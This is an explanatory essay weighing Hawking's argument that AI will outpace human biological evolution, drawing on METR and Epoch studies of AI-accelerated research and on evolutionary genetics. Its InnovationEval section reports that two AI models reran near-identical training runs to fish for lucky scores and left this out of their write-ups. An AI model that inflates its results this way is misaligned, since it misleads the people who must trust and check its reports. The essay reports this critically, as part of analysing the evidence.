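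Greenblatt's formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of machines, which is fairly optimistic. A stricter bottleneck would limit progress. If a researcher spends half their time writing code and the other half waiting for results, even instant code can only double what they achieve. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test which assumption is right. In their baseline model, labour and computing power can replace each other. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the result reversed, and each input became of little use without more of the other. A sample of four companies over ten years is too small to settle the matter.

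Scarce computing power also makes good judgement more valuable. Suppose that one in five of the ideas an experienced researcher chooses to test works, compared with one in twenty of the ideas an AI chooses. The AI then needs four times as many experiments for each success. It could make up for poor judgement by trying everything if experiments took little computing power, but experiments on the largest models take a great deal. But people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest, so poor judgement is a bigger obstacle to AI working without people than to faster progress.

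### How fast AI was improving in autumn 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has made the most detailed attempt to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. From mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's work from inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

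The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messy tasks, which a program or a language model cannot easily grade. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

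The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models matter because they are inconsistent with the argument, still possible from the public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump and then carried on at its old pace. Adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

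Whether this acceleration supports Hawking's argument depends on its cause. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimated that help from AI explained about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply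 of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy ideas then run out sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten. She means researchers who get ten days' work done in a day, which is different from a company with ten times the staff.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

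Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but attributes less of the speedup to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing them. He calculates that if Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to the ideas, AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. He inferred the increase from the company's incentives, so the calculation shows what could have happened. It also fits the bottleneck objection, since the extra ideas would have been worth less without the extra computing power.

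In a comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, with roughly steady progress before and after, and AI agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

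If reasoning training caused a single jump in pace, that would undermine the claim of an ever-increasing rate. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 gives this explanation some support. But even if reasoning training started the faster pace, AI might be sustaining it. As Cotra points out, when ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour to hold its new speed, and Anthropic's human workforce was growing at about the old rate. If there was only a single jump, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising.

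The table shows why a year of data isn't enough to decide between them. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of the compounding case leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so METR's conclusion about them is the one outsiders are least able to check.

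Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, in an interview published on 29 November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is more about the source of the progress than its pace, since AI could do a large share of the research while the overall pace held steady. More frequent releases don't settle whether progress is speeding up either, because each new model may be a smaller improvement.

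Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, progress has to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had passed an earlier warning level, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with unusually good information,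 and adds no new measurement.

### How much AI does without people

METR's assessment of Anthropic does not support Hawking's words "on its own". Chan and Huamani quote METR as writing that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon. In its May review, METR had already criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

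Even the companies blur this distinction. Kavukcuoglu used the term recursive self-improvement for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defined it in September as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Hawking meant improvement without human help, a much stronger condition, so a company that reports recursive self-improvement in the newer sense has not confirmed his prediction.

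OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November, estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the harder coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day.

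The success rate doubled quickly, in seven months. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and someone had already decided that each was worth doing. The figures show how much of the work AI can do under direction, not how quickly models improve. A research project also consists of many such tasks in sequence. An agent with a 46 per cent chance at each task, and nobody to correct its mistakes, would complete five in a row about 2 per cent of the time.

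Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, in which a model has to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

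Neither model came close to matching the human technique. Sol achieved 35 per cent of its gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, and 15 per cent after the testers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear, although the reasoning of both included the fact that it would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

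A later model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, but largely because it appeared to remember the published technique, and it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the technique, but it tried to rebuild it and gave up. Poor ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation, since these models also had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew. InnovationEval compares AI with a single human discovery, and both companies have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so their result is a poor guide to what AI could do in a year or two.

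The misleading write-ups may matter more than the low scores. A loop in which AI improves AI depends on telling real improvements from false ones. If the models inflate their results, people have to check each one, which limits how fast the loop can run. Without those checks, the next generation of AI may build on changes that didn't actually improve anything.

For now people also decide what the research is for. In its first post on the subject, in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even that system would work under human supervision. The company wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. InnovationEval suggests that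 the company still needs people for some of these decisions. If AI becomes better at choosing and checking research, keeping people in those jobs will slow the company down. Whether an AI improves itself on its own will then depend partly on whether its makers are willing to accept the delay.

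## How fast biological evolution changes humans

Hawking's argument compares the speed of human evolution with that of machines, and he had estimated the human rate in his 1996 lecture *Life in the Universe*. Human DNA has about three billion chemical letters. Each is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions, for a total of six billion bits. Hawking thought that much of this was redundant or inactive and put the useful part at about a hundred million bits, as much as in 50 Mills & Boon romances. He supposed that a few million of those bits had changed in the several million years since our ancestors were apes, a rate of "about a bit a year". He added that publishers brought out some 50,000 new books in English each year. At two million bits a book, that is a hundred billion bits a year.

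His arithmetic is right, but he gave no source for the few million bits. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* estimates that about 0.47 per cent of the letters in human DNA have changed since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which is some 14 million letters. Most of these changes had no effect. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite evidence that less than 15 per cent of human DNA is under detectable selection. If letters there changed as often as elsewhere, about two million of them changed, and they hold four million bits. They probably changed less often, because selection removes most errors in DNA that matters. By this rough check, Hawking's figure is reasonable as an upper estimate.

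The comparison with books is harder to defend, because it measures useful genetic information against raw text. A page of random letters contains more bits than a page of physics, since it is harder to predict. Hawking admitted that most of what publishers print is "garbage", and concluded that useful information accumulates in books millions, if not billions, of times faster than in DNA. His raw figures give a ratio of a hundred billion, which implies that between one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand of the bits in books are useful. He didn't explain how he chose these fractions.

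The result is very different if every new change to human DNA is counted, not just the useful ones. Each newborn carries several dozen new copying errors, and about 130 million babies are born each year. Together they add several billion new letters of DNA a year, or more than ten billion bits, nearly all of them useless or harmful. By this count, books add about ten times as many bits as DNA does. Hawking's much larger ratio depends on how slowly natural selection sorts the useful changes from the rest.

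### How much information selection can add

One person in a thousand carries the imaginary variant described earlier, which gives its carriers 10 per cent more children. By luck alone, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading to everyone, so if selection spreads it that far, selection has added log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, of information. The variant needs about 145 generations to go from one person in a thousand to all but one in a thousand, so selection adds about 0.07 bits per generation. The total for a species depends on how many variants selection can sort at the same time. That number is limited because each variant spreads only when some individuals leave fewer offspring than others, and a population can lose only so many offspring and still survive.

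The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura turned this limit into a formula. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, showed that

information gained per generation = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L,

where L is the substitutional load, the loss of fitness that a population bears while better variants replace worse ones. He estimated L at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, he calculated, animals had gained about a hundred million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This happens to be Hawking's figure for the useful information in human DNA.

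Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He argues that if each couple has N offspring, a species cannot gain more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. If every couple has four children and the population stays the same size, half the children must die or remain childless. Selection can at most determine which half, a gain of one bit. With eight children the limit is two bits. The limit applies to the whole body, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. He concedes that his proof is not rigorous.

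The physicist David MacKay had reached a much higher figure in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of G switches, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If each child copies a single parent, apart from mutations, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If children mix the switches of two parents, the gain is roughly √G, or 10,000 bits for a hundred million switches. Sex increases the gain because it can combine good switches from separate families in the same child. Without it, when one family outcompetes another, the losing family's good switches disappear.

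Worden considers this model absurd because cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and one broken enzyme can stop a chain however well the others work, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. He is right about variants that break something. But when each variant changes fitness by one per cent or less, multiplying and adding give almost the same answer (1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, against 1.02), so his objection is much weaker for traits that depend on thousands of small genetic differences. He also objects that selection cannot spread a good variant until mutation has produced it, whereas MacKay's population has plenty of good switches from the start. This second objection applies to every trait.

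Hledík and colleagues have since proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection makes the outcome of evolution differ from what chance alone would produce. In their result,

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the size of the population, C measures how unequally its members reproduce, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents. The older limits were stricter because they assumed, in effect, that selection does all the work. If a new variant has to take over the whole population at once, everyone without it must fail to reproduce, and the population gets only one bit for each unit of C. Weak selection merely tilts the odds in a process that chance would have carried to some conclusion anyway, and can yield up to N bits for the same cost.

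For humans, Hledík and colleagues set the effective population size, N, at 10,000. This is the number of breeding individuals that would show as much random drift as the real population did. With a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. The researchers think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and because selection that changes direction reverses its earlier effects.

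Comparing Hawking's figure of one bit a year with these requires converting years into generations. If a generation lasts about 27 years, close to the 26.3 years inferred for the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, one bit a year equals about 27 bits per generation.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Worden's limit, four children per couple | 1 | 0.04 |
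| Hawking's estimate | 27 | 1 |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, human example | 600 | 22 |
| MacKay's model with sex, 100 million switches | 10,000 | 370 |

Hawking's estimate exceeds the older limits but is well within the newer ones. If anything, he may have overstated the speed of human evolution. His conclusion about books also holds for the most generous figure in the table. Even if only one bit in a hundred thousand of new English text is useful, that text adds a million useful bits a year, compared with 370 from evolution.

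However, bits are a poor measure of ability. Under Worden's limit of less than one bit per generation, the human brain would have gained fewer than about 75,000 bits of new design in two million years. That is some nine kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a phone. Hawking made a similar point when he described the evolution of humans from early mammals as "a bit of fine-tuning". If so little information can make so much difference, a low rate in bits doesn't prove that human abilities change slowly, and one has to measure the abilities themselves to find out.

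### How fast a trait can change

Animal breeders have a simple rule for predicting how a trait will respond to selection, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S.

S, the selection differential, is the difference between a trait's average among the parents of the next generation, counting each parent once per child, and its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

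Suppose a test has a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely results spread) of 15 points, h² is 0.5, and parents score 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points, above the average. Their children's generation will score 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.75 points, higher than the last. The other half of the parents' advantage came from their circumstances or from luck, and disappears. At this pace, a rise of one standard deviation takes 20 generations, or 540 years. A breeder who let only the upper half reproduce would raise S to about 0.8 and get the same rise in two and a half generations, or about 70 years.

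Selection for some traits is less effective than this because it acts on only one parent. *Evolutionary rescue from climate change* applies a related equation to birds' egg-laying dates and halves the strength of selection because only females lay eggs.

Selection can only speed up evolution so much in a wild population, which has no breeder to protect it, because stronger selection means that more of its members die early or fail to reproduce. The breeder's equation seems to leave out this limit. Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger modelled it in the 1990s. In their models, the best value of a trait moves steadily as the environment changes, and the population evolves towards it. According to *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, a population that keeps pace stays a constant distance behind the best value. Falling further behind strengthens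 selection, which speeds up evolution until the population is changing as fast as the best value, but it also reduces the number of surviving offspring. At a distance called the critical lag, the population only just replaces itself, and if the environment changes any faster, the population declines towards extinction.

For a bell-shaped fitness curve, the maximum speed follows in two steps:

critical lag = √(2V × ln W)

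maximum change per generation = (h² / V) × critical lag.

Both lag and change are measured in standard deviations of the trait. W is the factor by which a perfectly adapted population would grow in a generation, and a larger V means that fitness falls more gently as the lag grows. If V is 25, a population five standard deviations behind has about 60 per cent as many surviving offspring as one with no lag. If W is also 1.5 and h² is 0.5, the critical lag is 4.5 standard deviations, and the population can change by at most 0.09 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation takes 11 generations, or about 300 years.

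Different assumptions would shift this result somewhat. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* lists what determines the limit in Lynch and Lande's model: how much the trait varies, its heritability, the strength of selection and the population's maximum growth rate. A later version adds generation time, which lowers the limit for humans because their generations are long. It also adds plasticity, an individual's ability to adjust without genetic change, as when a bird lays earlier in a warm spring. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025) uses a similar formula and finds that the predicted limits agree with data from wild populations.

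These models assume gradual change. If the best value jumps within a single generation, as it might if full AI arrived over a few years, the population must adapt before it dies out. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes work in which evolution can rescue the population only if the jump is not too large and the population starts out large. The human population of eight billion easily meets the second condition. In either case, the models apply only if people's survival or fertility depends on the trait.

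Over long periods human evolution has been far slower than the limit. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in volume over about three million years. The standard deviation of brain volume among people is about 10 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale tripling amounts to about 11 standard deviations, or one every 270,000 years. This fits Hawking's statement in the lecture that brains evolve over hundreds of thousands of years. But a long average can hide much faster change, because periods of growth, standstill and reversal partly cancel out. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* infers the rate over a single generation, because nobody has measured brain volumes in successive generations of any human population, living or fossil.

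### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Hawking also told his audience that biological evolution had produced "no detectable change" in human DNA in the ten thousand years of recorded history. By his own estimate, however, ten thousand bits should have changed in that time. That is only 0.01% of the useful bits, and nobody could have detected it in 1996. Geneticists can now read DNA from large numbers of old bones and directly compare people who lived at different times.

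The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. The team analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty is that a genetic variant can become more common simply because people who carry it move into a region. So the team first predicted which variants each person would carry from their genetic similarity to everyone else. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If a variant became steadily more or less common across the whole region by more than ancestry could explain, they attributed the trend to selection.

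They found 479 separate places in the genome that each had a more than 99 per cent probability of having been under selection, and estimated that the true number exceeds 3,800. The variant for blood group B rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent in some 6,000 years. A variant that is a major risk factor for coeliac disease rose from about zero to 20 per cent in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. Another variant, which makes people who inherit two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis, rose to about 9 per cent and then fell to 3 per cent over the last 3,000 years.

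Hawking was therefore wrong that nothing had changed, but the study's results are surprisingly close to his estimate of a bit a year. If each of the 3,800 cases counts as one bit, which overstates the change in variants that moved only part of the way, selection added about 0.4 bits a year. The typical advantage was also small. The median strength of selection at the 479 places was 0.86 per cent, less than a tenth of the advantage in the imaginary example. At that strength, a rare variant takes thousands of years to double in frequency. Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2 per cent of all the changes in variant frequency to selection in a consistent direction. Most of the rest came from migration, chance and other kinds of selection.

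Akbari and colleagues' results come from one part of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) looked at 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and found 31 clear signals of selection, many of them shared between regions. This count is much lower, but the ability to detect selection depends heavily on method and sample size, so it doesn't mean that selection was weaker elsewhere. Akbari and colleagues could confirm only 18 of the 38 places in the genome, outside the main immune region, that earlier scans of West Eurasians had identified.

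### Traits linked to cognition

Many of the clearest signs of natural selection involve immunity, but Hawking's argument concerns mental abilities. These depend on so many genes that selection barely changes how common any one variant is. Researchers therefore use a polygenic score, which adds up many variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people living today.

Akbari and colleagues found that the average polygenic score for intelligence-test results had risen by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, while the scores for household income and years of schooling had risen by 1.12 and 0.63. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago. These signals don't depend on a few unusual genes, since they disappeared only after the team removed between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome. The schooling signal remained when the team took the score's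 weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europeans, and a weaker signal remained with weights from comparisons within families.

People did not necessarily become cleverer by that amount. For most of the period there were no schools or intelligence tests, so selection must have acted on some other trait influenced by the same variants. Many of the variants that raise these scores also lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason. The team found no matching trend in the variants associated with brain volume.

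The standard deviations also measure change in the score, not in test results. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of only 0.23 standard deviations in the results, or about 3.5 points on an IQ scale.

Scores for education also partly reflect the home in which a child grows up. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* tested this with 1,095 sets of mother, father and child. A child whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. Allowing for the parents' scores cut this difference by about a third, to 0.22. The same adjustment cut the association for blood levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, by only about an eighth. Parents' genes seem to affect schooling partly through the way parents bring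 up their children.

How well a genetic score predicts an outcome also varies with the society. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* reports that, among people born in 1946, 1958 and 1970, genetic scores predicted education better in the later groups. If how much the same variants mattered changed within 25 years, nobody can say how much they mattered in the Bronze Age.

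### Selection in modern populations

Modern records avoid some of these problems because they show who had children. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher genetic scores for education tended to have fewer children and have them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Akbari and colleagues cite the Icelandic decline as evidence that selection pressures change, since it contrasts with the long rise they found.

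At that pace the score would fall by one standard deviation in a thousand years, about 13 times as fast as the ancient rise in the score for intelligence tests, though the two scores are not the same. This is still slow compared with social change. In the British groups, the share of people with a university degree rose from 9 per cent of those born in 1946 to 31 per cent of those born in 1970.

| Change | Standard deviations per generation | Years for one standard deviation |
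|---|---|---|
| Breeder who keeps the upper half, with h² = 0.5 | 0.4 | 70 |
| Maximum speed in the moving-environment example | 0.09 | 300 |
| Icelandic score for education, falling | 0.027 | 1,000 |
| West Eurasian score for light skin, rising | 0.005 | 5,600 |
| West Eurasian score for intelligence tests, rising | 0.002 | 13,500 |
| Brain volume, average over three million years | 0.0001 | 270,000 |

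Some rows concern the trait itself and others only a genetic score, but they show that Hawking's "hundreds of thousands of years" is too long a timescale for recent human evolution. Selection can noticeably shift a trait within a few thousand years, and in principle within a few centuries. The shift need not be useful, because selection favours whatever leads people to have more surviving children. In twentieth-century Iceland, that did not include the variants associated with more schooling.

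These corrections make little difference to Hawking's argument about speed. If selection did favour intelligence, as strongly as the population in the example could sustain, average ability would rise by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 1.4 IQ points, in a generation of 27 years. Machine ability would double ten times in the same period, even in the slowing case worked out earlier.

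## Whether humans are limited to biological evolution

The slow pace of human evolution supports Hawking's prediction only if humans have no faster way to improve. In his 2014 sentence, he implied that they had none. But Hawking himself had raised the best objection to this premise eighteen years earlier in *Life in the Universe*, where he described two faster ways and argued that one had already overtaken natural selection.

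### Three phases of evolution

Hawking divided the history of life into phases by how living things store and change information. In the Darwinian phase, which lasted about three and a half billion years, DNA held the information and natural selection changed it. Language, and especially writing, then allowed people to pass on information outside DNA. Hawking called this external transmission and thought it had dominated for the last ten thousand years or so. He expected this phase to be very short and to give way to self-designed evolution, in which living beings or machines would deliberately rewrite their own instructions.

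Hawking knew that some people would apply the word "evolution" only to genes, but he found this too narrow because "we are more than just our genes". He argued that people today may be no stronger or inherently cleverer than their cave-dwelling ancestors, but differ from them in the knowledge they have accumulated. He estimated that a major national library holds about five million books, or ten trillion bits, which is a hundred thousand times the useful information in human DNA. He added that the time this knowledge takes to build up had shrunk from hundreds or thousands of years to about 50 years or less.

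On this view, the claim that biological evolution limits humans is false as it stands, because a modern engineer's abilities depend on her training, reference books and colleagues as well as her DNA.

### How culture accumulates

Anthropologists call Hawking's "external transmission" "cumulative culture". Each generation learns the skills of the last and adds a few improvements, until people have skills that no one could have invented alone. Joseph Henrich of Harvard argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance far more to this process than to individual cleverness.

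One piece of evidence is a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Another is the fate of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The two men were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but lacked their local knowledge. They copied the practice of making flour from a fern called nardoo, but probably left out steps that remove a substance which destroys vitamin B1.

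Henrich also modelled how a population gains or loses skill. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or insight, and the next generation copies them. In his model,

change in average skill per generation = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α,

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. If α is 8 and β is 1, a population of 1,000 loses about half a unit of skill in each generation, while a population of 10,000 gains 1.8 units. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania, cut off by rising seas, apparently gave up bone tools and fishing. Archaeologists dispute that example, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak. Laboratory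 support is better. When Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, larger groups lost less of what they had learned and improved it more often.

Culture and living conditions may have raised measured mental ability too. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, puts the rise in intelligence-test scores at about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending. Participants suggested better nutrition, less lead in children's blood and smaller families as causes. At that rate, scores rise about eight points in a 27-year generation, nearly six times the 1.4 points possible from strong natural selection in the earlier example. The population's genes could not have changed that fast, though higher scores don't necessarily mean that people became more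 capable in every way.

### A record that can act

In the same lecture, Hawking argued that biology still limited humans, because the written record grows quickly but the brains that read it have changed only on the Darwinian timescale. He calculated that someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to finish a national library. Meanwhile, at his figure of 50,000 new English titles a year, publishers would add about 137 books every day. People therefore have to specialise in ever narrower fields. Hawking expected this to become a major limitation, and was certain that knowledge could not keep growing exponentially for long. He also worried that people still had the aggressive instincts of cave dwellers, which could now destroy them all.

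In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones showed that American inventors were getting older at their first invention and working in larger teams, both signs of what he called the burden of knowledge. Teams can divide the reading, but someone still has to understand how the parts fit together.

This reply makes Hawking's 2014 statement easier to defend. Biological evolution limits how much any one person can learn and use, even though it does not set the speed at which human knowledge grows. Institutions can work around that limit but cannot remove it.

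AI differs from earlier external records because it can also read and act. Until recently, recorded knowledge, such as a book on surgery, had no effect until a person learned and applied it. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments. At 100,000 words a book, that is more than a hundred million books, or about twenty of Hawking's national libraries. The models did not retain all of this text, but no person could read even a thousandth of it.

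For an individual, such a machine extends the advantage that writing gave. A doctor in a small town can consult it about subjects far outside her speciality, which eases the problem Hawking described. When only people could use the written record, every addition to it could make people more capable. But a machine that uses the record, adds to it and acts on the result can become more capable without anyone learning anything.

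Henrich's model shows roughly how much difference this makes. A person who learns from an expert takes years and usually falls short, which is why α is large. A copy of an AI model has every skill of the original, so α is zero and preserving what it has learned requires no minimum population. Identical copies also vary less than human learners do, which lowers β and leaves fewer lucky improvements to build on, but developers can make up for this by deliberately trying many different versions. AI therefore extends what humans can do, but also means they are no longer the only beings who accumulate culture. Whether humans can keep up depends on how they might change themselves or work with the machines.

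### Genetic engineering and embryo selection

In 1996 Hawking expected people to begin by repairing defects in single genes, such as the one behind cystic fibrosis. Intelligence depends on many genes and would be much harder to change, but he was sure that people would discover how to do it within the following century. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genomes. He had altered one gene in the hope of protecting them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

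Hawking's 18-year delay covers only the time an altered child takes to grow up. It leaves out the research beforehand and the people already alive. Even if every baby born from tomorrow had improved genes, they would take about 31 years to reach four billion, half of today's population, at 130 million births a year.

Editing is poorly suited to raising intelligence, because each variant contributes very little and researchers usually don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes the effect. Choosing among embryos avoids this problem. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, calculate a polygenic score, and let the parents implant the embryo with the highest. The expected gain in IQ points over an embryo picked at random is

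gain = i × 15 × √(h² / 2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and h² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves h² because siblings differ by only half the genetic variation in the population. The best of *n* embryos lies on average *i* standard deviations above the mean of the group. For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54, and for a hundred it is 2.51, so extra embryos soon add little.

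The best-known estimate comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples, assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings, and found an average gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. In the formula, this gain corresponds to a score that predicts half of the variation in IQ.

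No existing score comes close. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016, estimated that common genetic variants could predict at least 33 per cent, which gives a ceiling of about nine points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses later comparisons between siblings, which remove the effects of family background, and arrives at 14 per cent and a ceiling of six points. The score available in 2022 predicted 4.9 per cent. Applying the formula to each figure gives these average gains:

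| Share of IQ variation predicted | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (assumption in 2014) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 33% (ceiling estimated from 2016 data) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 14% (ceiling from sibling comparisons) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 4.9% (score available in 2022) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

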